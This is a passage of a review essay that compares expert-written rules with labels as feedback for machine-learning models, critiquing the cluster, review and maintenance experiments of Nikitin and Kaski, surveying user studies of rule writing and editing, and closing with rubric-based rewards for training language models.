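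Wang and colleagues used a similar design. Their participants each labelled 100 test comments before building any filters, used the three methods in random order and didn't lose time while the computer was working. The researchers scored each filter every 30 seconds, which showed when it stopped improving.

One hundred test cases per person was enough in that study because the results were averaged over 37 people. With a single expert, an accuracy of 80 per cent on 100 cases has a margin of error of about 8 points, which could easily hide the disk rule's gain of 3.5 points. With 2,000 cases, the margin is under 2 points. The telecom company can use that many without taking any of the engineer's time, because it already has records of which computers had trouble. A hospital that needs a doctor to judge every test case would have to accept a less precise estimate or pay for more labels.

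The split doesn't have to be exact. INTERVAL's score changed by less than a point when the maximum number of rules per label went from one to five. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) similarly found that, when dividing a language model's annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a wide range of splits came within a few per cent of the best result. The good splits for small models also worked for large ones. That study didn't involve rules, but it suggests that a pilot with a small model may be enough to find a reasonable split. The company does need to repeat the pilot when it buys a new type of laptop, because the model will be less accurate on those machines and a good rule about them will be worth more labels.

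## Experiments comparing rule feedback with label feedback under changed data

In three experiments published in 2021, Nikitin and Kaski tested their claim that rules extend to new data. One used simulated experts, another gave ten people almost the same task, and the third asked ten people for rules about product reviews. In each, a base model learned from old data and was then given new data of a different kind.

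### Forty simulated experts

The first experiment uses 400 artificial points, each with two features and a class of 1 or 0. The old data are two clusters of 100 points, one for each class. The new data are two more clusters in different places. The base model is a logistic regression trained only on the old data.

Each simulated expert used a decision tree, which classifies a point by applying up to four yes/no tests in a row. The researchers first fitted each tree to about 30 per cent of a mixture of old and new data. When the base model got a point wrong, an expert whose tree got it right gave that tree as a rule. If its tree was also wrong, the expert added the point to its training data, fitted a new tree and gave that instead. In the label version, the experts gave only the correct class.

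| Feedback | Accuracy on old data | Accuracy on new data | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Labels from 40 experts | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Rules from 40 experts | 100% | 88% | 94% |

Nikitin and Kaski call the rules' accuracy on both kinds of data striking. But the labels did better than the rules on the new data, and the 50 per cent figure for both kinds of data together depends heavily on where the researchers put the clusters.

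### An exclusive-or pattern

This is how the four clusters lie:

| | Feature 1 near 0 | Feature 1 near 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 near 6 (new data) | class 0 | class 1 |
| Feature 2 near 0 (old data) | class 1 | class 0 |

A low value of feature 1 indicates class 1 in the old data but class 0 in the new data, so the base model gets almost every new point wrong. Real data seldom change this completely.

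Taken together, the clusters form an exclusive-or pattern. A point belongs to class 0 if exactly one of its features is high, and to class 1 if both are high or both are low. No linear model can fit this pattern, and logistic regression is a linear model. It calculates a score,

score = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + b

and predicts class 1 if the score is positive. At the centres of the four clusters, the scores are:

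| | Feature 1 = 0 | Feature 1 = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 = 6 | 6w₂ + b | 6w₁ + 6w₂ + b |
| Feature 2 = 0 | b | 6w₁ + b |

The scores at the two class 1 centres, lower left and upper right, add up to 6w₁ + 6w₂ + 2b, and the scores at the two class 0 centres have the same sum. Classifying all four centres correctly would require the first sum to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. Seilkhan and Taizhanov (2026), in *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem*, give a similar proof and credit the original observation to Minsky and Papert.

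A straight line can classify at most three of the four clusters correctly. With the spread that Nikitin and Kaski chose, this gives an accuracy of about 74 per cent.

A two-step rule avoids this difficulty and classifies about 99.7 per cent of the points correctly. If feature 2 is above 3, the rule predicts class 1 when feature 1 is also above 3. Otherwise, it predicts class 1 when feature 1 is below 3. The experts could express this rule, but the model that received labels could not represent it, however many labels it had.

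### More experts, and a fairer test

The paper's appendix gives results for seven group sizes.

| Experts | Rules: old data | Rules: new data | Rules: both | Labels: old data | Labels: new data | Labels: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5% | 50% | 60.3% | 96.5% | 49.5% | 73% |
| 5 | 96% | 47% | 71.5% | 97.5% | 49.5% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 99% | 65% | 82% | 28% | 50% | 59.3% |
| 20 | 100% | 45% | 72.5% | 1.5% | 78% | 39.8% |
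| 30 | 99.5% | 56.5% | 78% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 88% | 94% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 81% | 90.5% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The main text reports the group of 40, which had the best result for rules on new data. With 20 experts the rules got only 45 per cent of the new points right, fewer than with 10. On the new data alone, rules were clearly ahead of labels only in the group of ten. (The last figure for labels in that row must be a mistake, since 28 and 50 per cent average 39.)

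The experts' trees may explain why the rules were so erratic. The fitting program, CART, chooses one question at a time, taking the one that best separates the classes. In an exclusive-or pattern, no single question separates them, so the first choice is close to random, and a short tree may have too few questions left to capture the pattern. On average, a quarter of the experts were limited to one question and so could not describe the whole pattern.

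With one or five experts, label feedback beat rule feedback on the old and new data combined. Its 73 per cent accuracy is about the best a straight-line boundary can achieve. Further corrections made the model trained on labels worse. Almost all of them came from the new data, and once they outweighed the old points, logistic regression kept roughly the same boundary but swapped the classes it predicted on each side.

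A company that no longer owns any of the old machines wouldn't mind this, and would prefer label feedback, which scored 100 per cent, to rule feedback, which scored 88. A company with both kinds of machine could keep the original model for the old ones and use the retrained model for the new ones. In this experiment, those models score 99.5 and 100 per cent on their own data, better than the rules did. The company would need to know which machines are new, but in this experiment feature 2 identifies them.

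Measuring what the rules themselves contribute requires giving the labels to a model that can also fit exclusive-or. Seilkhan and Taizhanov nearly supply this missing control. They trained two models on the same labels from four such clusters of 100 points each. Logistic regression classified 71 per cent of the test points correctly, and a neural network with four hidden units classified all of them correctly. The network did equally well when each cluster had 25 points. Their clusters were somewhat tighter than Nikitin and Kaski's, but similar enough for the result to be relevant.

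A full experiment would have four versions.

| | Cannot fit exclusive-or | Can fit exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Logistic regression (tested) | Small neural network or two-level tree (not tested) |
| Rules | One-question rules only (not tested) | Rules with several questions (tested) |

Nikitin and Kaski compare the top left with the bottom right, so both the kind of feedback and the kind of model change. A fair test would compare the two cells in the right-hand column and give the label version a comparable amount of information. If the 30 per cent refers to all 400 points, each simulated expert had learned from about 120 of them before giving any feedback, while the label version received only the labels for points that the base model had got wrong.

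### Ten people and the same clusters

For the second experiment, Nikitin and Kaski generated data in the same way and asked ten people for rules. Each participant gave 8 to 10 pieces of feedback, for a total of 93.

| Feedback | Accuracy on old data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Labels, all ten people | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Rules, all ten people | 99.5% | 99.8% |

People's rules did better than the simulated experts' rules. On the new data, though, their advantage over labels was only 0.3 percentage points. Almost all of the difference was again on the old data. The label version again used a linear model.

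It's also odd that label feedback did so badly on the old data. The old clusters had 100 points each, and there were only 93 corrections. If logistic regression had weighted every point equally, the old data would have outweighed the corrections, and the model would still have classified the old data correctly. The retraining must have given the corrections extra weight or dropped the old data. Nikitin and Kaski don't describe how they retrained the model. The rule version instead kept the base model and averaged its predictions with those of the rules. A matching label version would average the base model's predictions with those of a second model trained on the corrections.

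People's rules varied widely in accuracy, which the pooled result doesn't show. The researchers also tested each person's rules separately, and three of the ten sets got half or fewer of the new points right. The paper measures experience by the share of the data an expert has seen, and lists that share for each participant.

| Experience | Accuracy of each person's rules on new data |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99%, 100%, 100% |
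| 3% | 99.5%, 98.5%, 100%, 50% |
| 1% | 99.5%, 47%, 1.5% |

(The list gives two participants the same number, so this assumes that the second of them is the tenth person.) If the shares refer to 400 points, the least experienced people had seen about four, and two of those three wrote rules that failed. This makes sense, but it changes what the experiment shows. The people who did well had probably seen examples of the new data before they wrote any rules, and could revise a rule whenever it failed on a new point. Their rules didn't have to extend to data that nobody had shown them. Neither experiment with clusters tests the harder task of the engineer, who uses her knowledge of how memory works to predict how a new type of laptop will behave.

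For a company with one expert, the individual results are more relevant than the pooled one. Three failures in ten is consistent with a true failure rate of about 11 to 60 per cent. Pooling evidently helped because training gave the good rules enough weight to overcome the bad ones, but it requires several experts and labelled cases that show whose rules work.

Scores near 50 per cent may also have a technical cause. The published formula can let the rules correct one new cluster and leave the other wrong, which would give a score of about 50 per cent. The base model is almost certain of class 1 in the upper-left cluster, and a rule that returns 0 for class 0 can't bring the final score there below 0.5. Such a rule therefore can't correct that cluster while the base model stays frozen. The participants who scored 99 per cent must have had their class 0 rules coded differently. Anyone who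 repeats the experiment should first check how these rules were coded.

The paper contains two further inconsistencies. The text gives alpha, the base model's share, as 0.5 in this experiment, but the results table gives 0.3, which would raise the rules' share from 50 to 70 per cent. The table also gives the pooled rules' accuracy on old and new data together as 74.3 per cent, although the separate figures, 99.5 and 99.8, average 99.7. The 74.3 was probably copied by mistake from the row above, where it fits. This error doesn't affect the conclusions, but the discrepancy in alpha might.

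### Film reviews to product reviews

The third experiment is closer to real work. The researchers trained the base model, again logistic regression, to tell positive from negative film reviews, then tested it on reviews from 25 other topics, including electronics, groceries and software. People wrote 281 rules for these reviews, about 11 per topic.

Exclusive-or is much less of a problem here because a word such as "funny" suggests the same label in most reviews. A linear model can learn a weight for a word as easily as a person can write a rule about it. Any advantage of rule feedback is therefore more likely to come from the rules' content, so this is a better test of the idea than the clusters were.

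Nikitin and Kaski compared four methods on each topic: the film-review model alone, that model with labels, that model with rules, and a model trained on reviews of the topic itself. They write in the main text that rules were more accurate than labels or no feedback for most topics, but in the appendix they say only that rules did no worse than labels in the majority of cases. Rules beat all three alternatives at some value of alpha in only four of the 25 topics. One of these was jewellery and watches, where the film-review model with rules did better than a model trained on jewellery reviews.

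The qualifier "at some value of alpha" is a problem because the researchers picked the best alpha from a plot of accuracy on the test reviews. When alpha is 1, the rules have no influence and the method is just the film-review model. So if the range of values includes 1, the best accuracy on the plot can't be lower than the accuracy without feedback, even if every rule is useless.

Picking the best of several noisy scores also makes a method look better than it is. Suppose a model classifies 80 per cent of reviews correctly and a team tests it on 400. The measured accuracy will typically be off by about 2 points. If the team tries five equally good settings with independent errors, the best score will overstate the true accuracy by more than 2 points on average. The real bias would be smaller because neighbouring values of alpha share the same test reviews and most of the same predictions,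 but readers can't tell from the published curves how much smaller. The label version had no such setting to adjust.

This would be easy to fix because the best values of alpha were similar across topics. The researchers could choose alpha on 24 topics, test it on the twenty-fifth, and repeat this until each topic has been used for testing. If rule feedback still did better on most topics, the result would be much more convincing.

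The film-review dataset has 25,000 training reviews, so if the researchers simply added one label for each of the 281 rules, the new labels made up about 1 per cent of the training data and could hardly have changed the model. The corrections may therefore have had too little weight here, although they seem to have had too much with the clusters. A fair comparison would tune the weight of the labels as carefully as the weight of the rules, using reviews kept out of the test set.

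Even if rules work better than labels when each method gets the same number of reviews, labels might work better when each gets the same amount of time. Participants saw the correct class of each review before they wrote a rule, so they spent all their effort on rules and none on labeling.

### A comparison with the model held fixed

Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, ran a similar test with a control that Nikitin and Kaski's experiments lack. They trained models on film reviews in which people had marked the words that showed the reviewer's opinion, though a marked word gives less information than a rule. For each kind of model, they trained one version on the labels alone and another on the same labels plus the marks, then tested both on reviews from other sources.

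The cleanest case is a support vector machine, which was a linear model here, as logistic regression is.

| Test reviews | Labels only | Labels and marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Films, same source as the training data | 75.2% | 79.1% |
| Amazon products | 50.9% | 68.7% |
| Yelp | 55.7% | 74.8% |

The difference on films was small enough to be chance. The marks added about 18 points on Amazon and 19 on Yelp. Both versions were linear, so a richer model can't explain those gains. The gain was often smaller with language models of the time. On Yelp, one way of using the marks raised ELECTRA from 79.0 to 84.6 per cent. Another, which trains one model to pick out the important words and a second to judge by those words alone, raised it to 94.7 per cent. BERT gained on Amazon but not reliably on tweets. Marking a quarter of the reviews often worked as well as marking all of them.

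This supports Nikitin and Kaski's main idea, that an expert's reasons can help most when the data change. Testing only on more film reviews would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

However, the benefit depended on the task. Katakkar and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of sentences, in which the model decides whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second. The marks gave no reliable improvement, and ELECTRA did worse with them, falling from 86.5 to 81.9 per cent on one set of new sentences. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from which words people marked. In the film reviews, people marked about 21 per cent of the vocabulary at least once, and words like "amazing" mean much the same in a review of a kettle. In the sentence pairs, they marked about 80 per cent, and a word that supports implication in one pair may support contradiction in the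 next, so the marks are less likely to help with new data.

People made the marks in addition to the labels, and the study also didn't test whether they could have helped more by using that time to label extra reviews, or a few from Amazon.

### Rules on working computers

Nikitin and Kaski's 2022 study of office computers is their only experiment with rules from maintenance experts. On data from 1,075 machines, 20 rules raised the system's F1 from 0.77 to 0.81. If false alarms and missed problems were equally common, an F1 of 0.77 would mean that 23 of every 100 warnings were false and that the system missed 23 of every 100 machines that went on to have trouble. At 0.81, both figures would be 19. That is a useful improvement for 20 rules, if it holds up on other machines.

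The study did not test label feedback, so it shows that rules improved the base model but not that they were a better use of the experts' time than labels. Labels would have been easy to get because the company's logs already contain the right answers. The researchers could have retrained the model on the latest logged answers without asking anyone.

A second control would address the same problem as the clusters. A rule about alerts over two days may help because it uses a count that the base model never had. Giving the model that count as an extra input, without the expert's threshold or conclusion, would show how much of the gain came from the count and how much from her judgement about it.

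The researchers also built a simulator so that others could repeat such experiments under controlled conditions. It helps test how the method behaves when experts are careless or rules conflict. It can't measure how good real engineers' rules are, because whoever sets up a simulation decides what makes a computer fail and how much the experts know about it.

In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Methods for Predictive Maintenance and Beyond* (2024), Nikitin writes that the method resolved the lack of ways to learn from experts' explicit feedback. He describes successful large-scale trials of the thesis's methods with Elisa, a Finnish telecom company, and mentions five patent applications, one already granted. "Resolved" is too strong, because the method's two published user studies had ten people each and its field trial had no label-feedback control. The trials do show that engineers' rules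 can run in a working system, which most research on this subject does not test.

The 2022 study also includes a projected 50 per cent reduction in complaints, but nobody counted complaints before and after. To measure the effect, the company could switch the rules on in a randomly chosen half of its customers' offices, run only the base model in the others, and compare the number of complaints after a few months.

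## Other studies in which people supplied or judged rules

Nikitin and Kaski's user studies had ten participants each and didn't give rules and labels equal time. Other researchers have asked people to judge rules proposed by a program, write rules from scratch or edit rules a program had learned, and some timed the work.

### Judging proposed rules

Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Weak Supervision*, asked nine people with computer science backgrounds to judge rules for telling positive reviews from negative ones. Each rule paired a single word with a label, such as "awful" with negative. Participants said whether the rule would be right more often than chance, or that they didn't know. If they needed to, they could look at four review snippets containing the word. The system turned the accepted rules into weak labels and trained a model on them.

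People judged a word faster than they labelled a review, and each judgement improved the model more than each label did. The last two rows of this table show the average times multiplied by the number of answers.

| | Amazon reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to judge a rule | 8.3 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Average time to label a review | 10.3 seconds | 24.3 seconds |
| Labels needed to match 200 judged rules | about 600 | over 1,000 |
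| Total time for the rules | 28 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total time for the labels | 103 minutes | over 6.7 hours |

The comparison put rules at a disadvantage because a program supplied the labels and never made a mistake, whereas real people mislabelled about 2 per cent of the Amazon reviews and 9 per cent of the film reviews. Rules did benefit from being able to put weak labels on thousands of reviews that nobody had read, while the label method learned only from the labelled ones.

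Judging a rule was no longer faster than labeling a single example when the examples were photographs. Each rule gave the same label to a group of similar photos, and participants looked through up to 35 of them to judge whether the group showed sport. Judging a rule took 8.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds to label one photo.

The words were also easy to judge, since any English reader knows that "awful" is negative. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) describes a check on subtler rules, which a program had generated to separate easily confused categories of queries from the retailer Flipkart. Its three authors each reviewed 50 rules and accepted 87.3 per cent on average. Outsiders might have been stricter, and the authors recommend having a domain expert approve the rules where mistakes would be serious.

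Experts can also judge whether rules are worth writing. *Development of the user-friendly decision aid Rule-based Evaluation and Support Tool (REST)* (2025) describes a checklist for deciding whether rules could extract a given kind of information from text. A senior and a junior expert agreed on 11 of 12 kinds. They disagreed about biomarkers because the senior expert saw that a list of biomarker names wouldn't be enough to find their values. The junior expert, who had no experience with language processing, took 130 minutes, about 11 per kind.

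### Writing rules from scratch

Ratner and colleagues tested Snorkel on 15 biomedical researchers at a two-day workshop. All could program in Python, but few had used Snorkel. On the first day, they had seven hours of teaching and practice, including two and a half hours to write rules for finding married couples in news articles. For comparison, Ratner and colleagues trained models on about 2,500 labels from online crowd workers, which is seven hours of labeling at ten seconds per label.

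| | Rules | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 30.4 | 20.9 |
| Best | 48.7 | 29.5 |
| Worst | 12.0 | 11.7 |

Eight participants matched or beat the models trained on labels, and one declined to write any rules. Counting the teaching time against the rules was fair, perhaps even harsh, because people only have to learn Snorkel once. But different people supplied the rules and the labels, so the study compares two groups as well as two kinds of feedback. The task also made no use of the participants' biomedical knowledge. Snorkel's developers scored 54.2 on the same task with 11 rules, some of which drew on a database of known facts. So after one day of training, most participants were still well below the level that practised rule writers could reach.

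*DALL*, whose form for text rules also offers suggestions from a language model, compares three groups of nine people with similar backgrounds. To label 370 restaurant reviews, one group worked by hand, one used Snorkel rules and one used DALL. Accuracy rose quickly at first with both Snorkel and DALL, but then rose more slowly with Snorkel. Labelling by hand improved steadily and ended clearly more accurate than Snorkel and about as accurate as DALL.

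The researchers counted unlabelled reviews as errors, so someone who had labelled 100 of the 370 by hand could score no more than 27 per cent. The score therefore measures how fast people get through the reviews, not how good a model trained on those 100 labels would be. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from 2023, labelled the reviews about as accurately as DALL's users and slightly faster, so the task hardly needed people's rules.

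A second task had 10,000 tweets, too many to label by hand in the time available. DALL's users reached 85 per cent accuracy on it much sooner than the other groups. Nine more people reused the rules they had written for restaurant reviews and quickly reached high accuracy on the tweets, which is modest evidence that rules can carry over to a new kind of text.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where 37 people built comment filters, writing rules for 15 minutes gave higher precision than labelling for the same time, but a similar F1. In interviews and surveys, participants found labelling easiest when they had only an intuitive sense of what they wanted to remove, and rules easiest when they had a specific topic in mind, such as news of a bombing that had affected them personally. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find any to label, whereas a rule can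 be written without examples.

By the same logic, an engineer should label a laptop if they sense that it is failing but can't say why, and should write a rule if they have just read a recall notice.

The precision of people's rules fell during the first five minutes and then levelled off. Participants mostly added new categories of unwanted comments, because narrowing an existing rule was harder. The two methods also used different models. The rules removed comments directly, while the labels trained a classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same rules would have worked as training data.

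### Editing rules that a program has learned

People who write rules often ask for a starting point. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), participants wrote rule books for a language model that labelled data, and one said, "It was hard to set the right rules." Two participants suggested that the system generate new rules automatically.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) built HEPHA, an interface for RAPID, the system that learns image-labelling rules from a few examples. Users can label more images or drag conditions into and out of the rules. Sixteen people, none of them experts on birds or eyes, tried three systems: HEPHA, a version of it without rule editing, and a neural network trained only on labels. The tasks were to recognise four kinds of warbler, glaucoma, people's occupations and types of room. Participants had up to 20 minutes per task and could stop early once accuracy passed 60 per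 cent.

Average accuracy with rule editing was between 87 and 91 per cent, about nine points higher than without it. The neural network was about 40 points less accurate than HEPHA, which isn't surprising with so few images. The nine-point gain is better evidence for the value of rule editing, because both versions of HEPHA learned the same kind of rules. Nikitin and Kaski's experiments with clusters lacked this control.

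For occupations and rooms, people spent about the same time with and without editing. For birds and glaucoma, they spent five or six minutes longer when they could edit, and using that extra time to label more images instead might have closed part of the gap. Participants usually edited the rules first. When accuracy stopped rising, they locked the conditions they liked and labelled more images so that the program could learn other conditions.

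Fourteen of the 16 participants found HEPHA the most helpful tool. They also reported less effort with it than with the version that had no editing (p = 0.04), but this was one of ten workload comparisons, so the result could easily be due to chance.

In *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics*, Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019) asked six engineers who specialised in writing text rules to produce rules for finding sentences about communication between the parties to a contract. Four used a system called RulesLearner to select and edit rules that a program had learned from IBM's procurement contracts. The other two wrote rules from scratch in a similar interface. The researchers tested the resulting rules on contracts from outside IBM.

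| | F1 on the new contracts |
|---|---|
| Four engineers who edited learned rules | 0.55, 0.39, about 0.35 and 0.11 |
| One engineer of similar experience, from scratch | 0.22 |
| One engineer with over ten years' experience, from scratch | 0.56 |
| Neural network trained on labels | 0.36 to 0.44 |

(The third score follows from the average the researchers report.) The paper's introduction gives the engineers' advantage over the neural network as 35.58 to 43.72 per cent, but those figures are the network's F1 range. The four editors averaged 0.35, slightly below the network. Combining the rules of any three editors worked better, and three of the four possible combinations scored 0.55, about as well as the most experienced engineer.

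The engineer who scored 0.11 had reached 0.78 on the training contracts. She said afterwards that she had never worked on this category of sentence, and the researchers suspect that she chose rules by their training scores, which were always on the screen. Showing people a rule's measured precision can therefore do harm if they don't know enough about the subject to judge the rule themselves.

Editing a model's rules can bring it closer to what people know and further from its training data. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Editable XAI* with 43 people, recruited through a university mailing list, who worked on predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. The researchers gave everyone a guideline rule learned from one part of the data and trained the AI on a different part. One group could only read the AI's rules, a second edited them by hand, and a third edited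 them with automatic suggestions.

| | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the AI's training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on data like the guideline's | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editing by hand lowered scores by 19 points on the first kind of data and raised them by 22 on the second, although the overall difference between groups on the second kind wasn't statistically significant. A company with new laptops might welcome that trade-off if the engineer's knowledge fits them, as the researchers made sure it did in this study.

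The suggestions helped on both kinds of data and halved the editing time. Participants in an earlier part of the project had trouble choosing thresholds, and one wanted to know what a normal resting blood pressure was. That supports the chess study's approach, in which players said "high" or "low" and the program chose the numbers. Many participants also kept rules that made sense to them even though the guideline was more accurate.

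People who edited the rules were much better at predicting the AI's answers. For heart disease, those who edited by hand predicted 89 per cent of the answers correctly without looking at the rules, compared with 61 per cent for those who could only read the rules. This is partly because the AI was now following rules they had written themselves.

### Removing conditions in intensive care

Yang (2024), in *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning*, tried a more limited kind of editing at Leiden University Medical Center. A program had learned five rules from data on about 9,700 patients to predict who would return to intensive care within seven days. One expert from the hospital reviewed the rules and could reject a rule if it contained an irrelevant variable. The program then had to learn a replacement without that variable.

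The expert objected to two rules. The first predicted a low risk partly because staff had measured the patient's platelets at least twice in the first 24 hours. Its replacement kept the other conditions but required two measurements of white blood cells instead. That condition does not seem any more relevant.

The second rule had only one condition, a high level of white blood cells, and picked out 464 patients with a 16 per cent chance of readmission. The new rule also had only one, that no value for CRP, a marker of inflammation, was available from the last 24 hours. It picked out 839 patients with a 3 per cent chance. If the expert objected because one condition was too few, the program hadn't fixed the problem, and the model had lost a rule for a high-risk group.

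The edits barely changed the model's overall accuracy. Before and after each one, the model had about a 70 per cent chance of ranking a readmitted patient above one who was not readmitted. Yang writes that removing irrelevant conditions increases physicians' trust, but the pilot didn't measure trust.

### Who took part and what they gained

| Study | People | Work on rules | Equal time for labels? | Effect on accuracy | Trust and effort |
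|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boecking and colleagues | 9 lay people | Judged | No, but timed | 200 rules matched 600 or more labels | Faster than labels on text, slower on photos |
| Ratner and colleagues | 15 scientists, outside their field | Wrote | Yes, but other people labelled | F1 of 30.4 against 20.9 | One person declined to write rules |
| *DALL* | 36 people with computing backgrounds | Wrote | Yes, for 30 minutes | Fast start; Snorkel rules ended behind labels | Most found DALL easy after a short tutorial |
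| Wang and colleagues | 37 lay people | Wrote | Yes, 15 minutes | Higher precision, similar F1 | Rules more demanding and frustrating |
| Zhou and colleagues | 16 lay people | Edited | Roughly, on two of four tasks | About 9 points higher | 14 of 16 preferred editing |
| Yang and colleagues | 6 professional rule writers | Edited or wrote | No label group | F1 from 0.11 to 0.56 | All six would use the tool |
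| Chen and colleagues | 43 lay people | Edited | No label group | Lower on old data, higher on guideline data | Better understanding; suggestions halved the time |
| Yang | 1 hospital expert | Rejected | No label group | Almost none | Trust not measured |

The studies that gave rules and labels equal time used lay people or scientists working outside their field. The two studies with people working in their own field had no label group. So none of them tested the choice the engineer faces, which is whether to spend an hour on rules or on labels in a subject she knows well.

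### Simulated experts and real people

A simulated expert can usually calculate exactly how precise a rule is. Boecking and colleagues' simulated expert accepted a rule if it was right on at least 70 per cent of the cases it covered, and the one used to test INTERVAL in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* made a similar calculation. Real people have to guess a rule's precision, but after about 100 judgements, models trained on their answers did almost as well as those trained on the simulated expert's.

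One reason is that the mistakes people are most likely to make matter least. Boecking and colleagues' analysis suggests ranking rules by

(2 × precision − 1) × coverage

If two rules each cover 10 per cent of cases, one with 90 per cent precision scores 0.08 and one with 55 per cent scores 0.01. Wrongly accepting or rejecting the second rule therefore changes little. A broad rule that is usually wrong would do far more damage. People can generally spot such a rule when it is about everyday words, but they may not when it is about graphics drivers.

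HEPHA can also be compared with an earlier test in which Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran RAPID with a script in place of the user. The script's edits raised accuracy by 19 points on birds and not at all on glaucoma, an average of about 9.5. In HEPHA, real people's edits raised accuracy by about 9 points on average across the two subjects, but took extra minutes that the script didn't need.

Simulations can also overstate how well labels work, since a simulated labeller is always right. Replacing the simulation with people can therefore worsen the results for both rules and labels, and it isn't obvious beforehand which will worsen more.

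Real people also differ from one another far more than most simulations allow. At the Snorkel workshop, participants' F1 scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7. Some people also don't pay attention. In the timing study for *Beyond Labels*, 22 people failed the attention checks, leaving 101, even though only graduates with a record of approved work could take part.

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared simulated and real users, but it studied which kinds of explanation help people with a task, not rules. Of the 17 differences that appeared with simulated users, seven also appeared with real users, who showed no others. The simulated users behaved like the better-performing half of the real users. If the same is true of rules, researchers can use simulations to discard weak methods with little effort, but a method that passes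 still needs a trial with people.

Fatigue is harder to assess because most of these sessions lasted two hours or less. One of Chen and colleagues' participants threw out her rules after four rounds of changes and started again. The pathology logs are better evidence about long-term use because they record experts adding rules for years. But those pathologists added a rule only when a case required one, and nobody asked them to judge 200 rules in a row.

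## Expert criteria as feedback for language models

An answer from a language model can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so a reviewer often can't give it a single correct label. She can instead write a rubric, which is a weighted list of what a good answer should contain and avoid. A program can then use the rubric to train the model.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the use of criteria as feedback to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model gave feedback based on a fixed set of written principles. Those principles applied to every prompt, while many newer rubrics apply to only one. Single-prompt rubrics take more of an expert's time because each prompt needs a new one, although a rubric can score any number of answers to its prompt.

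### From criteria to a reward

Suppose the engineer's company wants to train a language model to answer employees' questions about their computers. For the question "Why is my laptop so slow today?", she writes four criteria. Their weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gave weights to essential, important and optional criteria and to pitfalls that an answer should avoid.

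| Criterion | Kind | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the employee to check free disk space | Essential | 1.0 | yes |
| Suggests restarting the laptop | Important | 0.7 | no |
| Avoids advice to delete system files | Pitfall | 0.9 | yes |
| Offers an appointment with an engineer | Optional | 0.3 | yes |

The last column shows the verdicts of a judge, a second language model that reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

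(1.0 + 0.9 + 0.3) / (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.3) = 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that it earns higher rewards. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question and the judge scores them all. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

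Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Because of the division, only the relative differences between scores matter. If half the answers score 0.76 and half score 0.66, their advantages are the same as if they had scored 1 and 0. A judge's small mistakes can therefore have a large effect when the answers are similar.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge all the criteria at once and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum. In the earlier experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2, the formula weighed the rules better than the language model did, but the researchers had fitted its weights to data. Gunjal and colleagues set theirs by hand and describe such fixed weights as potentially brittle. The weighted sum does let the engineer see which criterion lowered an answer's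 score.

### A hundred graded search queries

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used experts' reasons to train a model that turns a user's question into a search query. The researchers work for the investment company Vanguard and intend the method for financial documents, but they tested it on general-knowledge questions.

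The researchers first drew 100 pairs of a question and a rewritten query. The sample included both changed and copied questions, and both successful and failed searches. For each pair, an expert read the passages the search had returned and graded from 0 to 2 whether they answered the question. The expert then explained the grade by assessing four aspects of the query, which became the rubric.

| Criterion | Weight |
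|---|---|
| Keeps what the user wanted to know | 0.35 |
| Keeps or adds the important names, dates and places | 0.25 |
| Uses specific terms that narrow the search | 0.25 |
| Is one clean line that a search engine can use | 0.15 |

A judge model scores each query 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion, and the program halves these scores before applying the weights. A query that keeps the user's meaning and is clean, but drops one name and is a little vague, might score 2, 1, 1 and 2. Its rubric score would be 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75.

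The final reward is a weighted average of the rubric score and an automatic one, much as Nikitin and Kaski average rules with a base model. The researchers tried giving the rubric 15, 30 and 45 per cent of the weight. The automatic score depends mainly on how high the passages containing the answer rank in the results. It also falls if the query shares few words with the question, so a good query that replaces "the king who abdicated" with "Edward VIII" can score lower. The rubric may partly compensate, because it measures whether the meaning is the same.

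In this way, 100 graded examples provided a reward for training on about 79,000 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, learned to write queries and wrote eight for each question.

### Why all-or-nothing rewards stall

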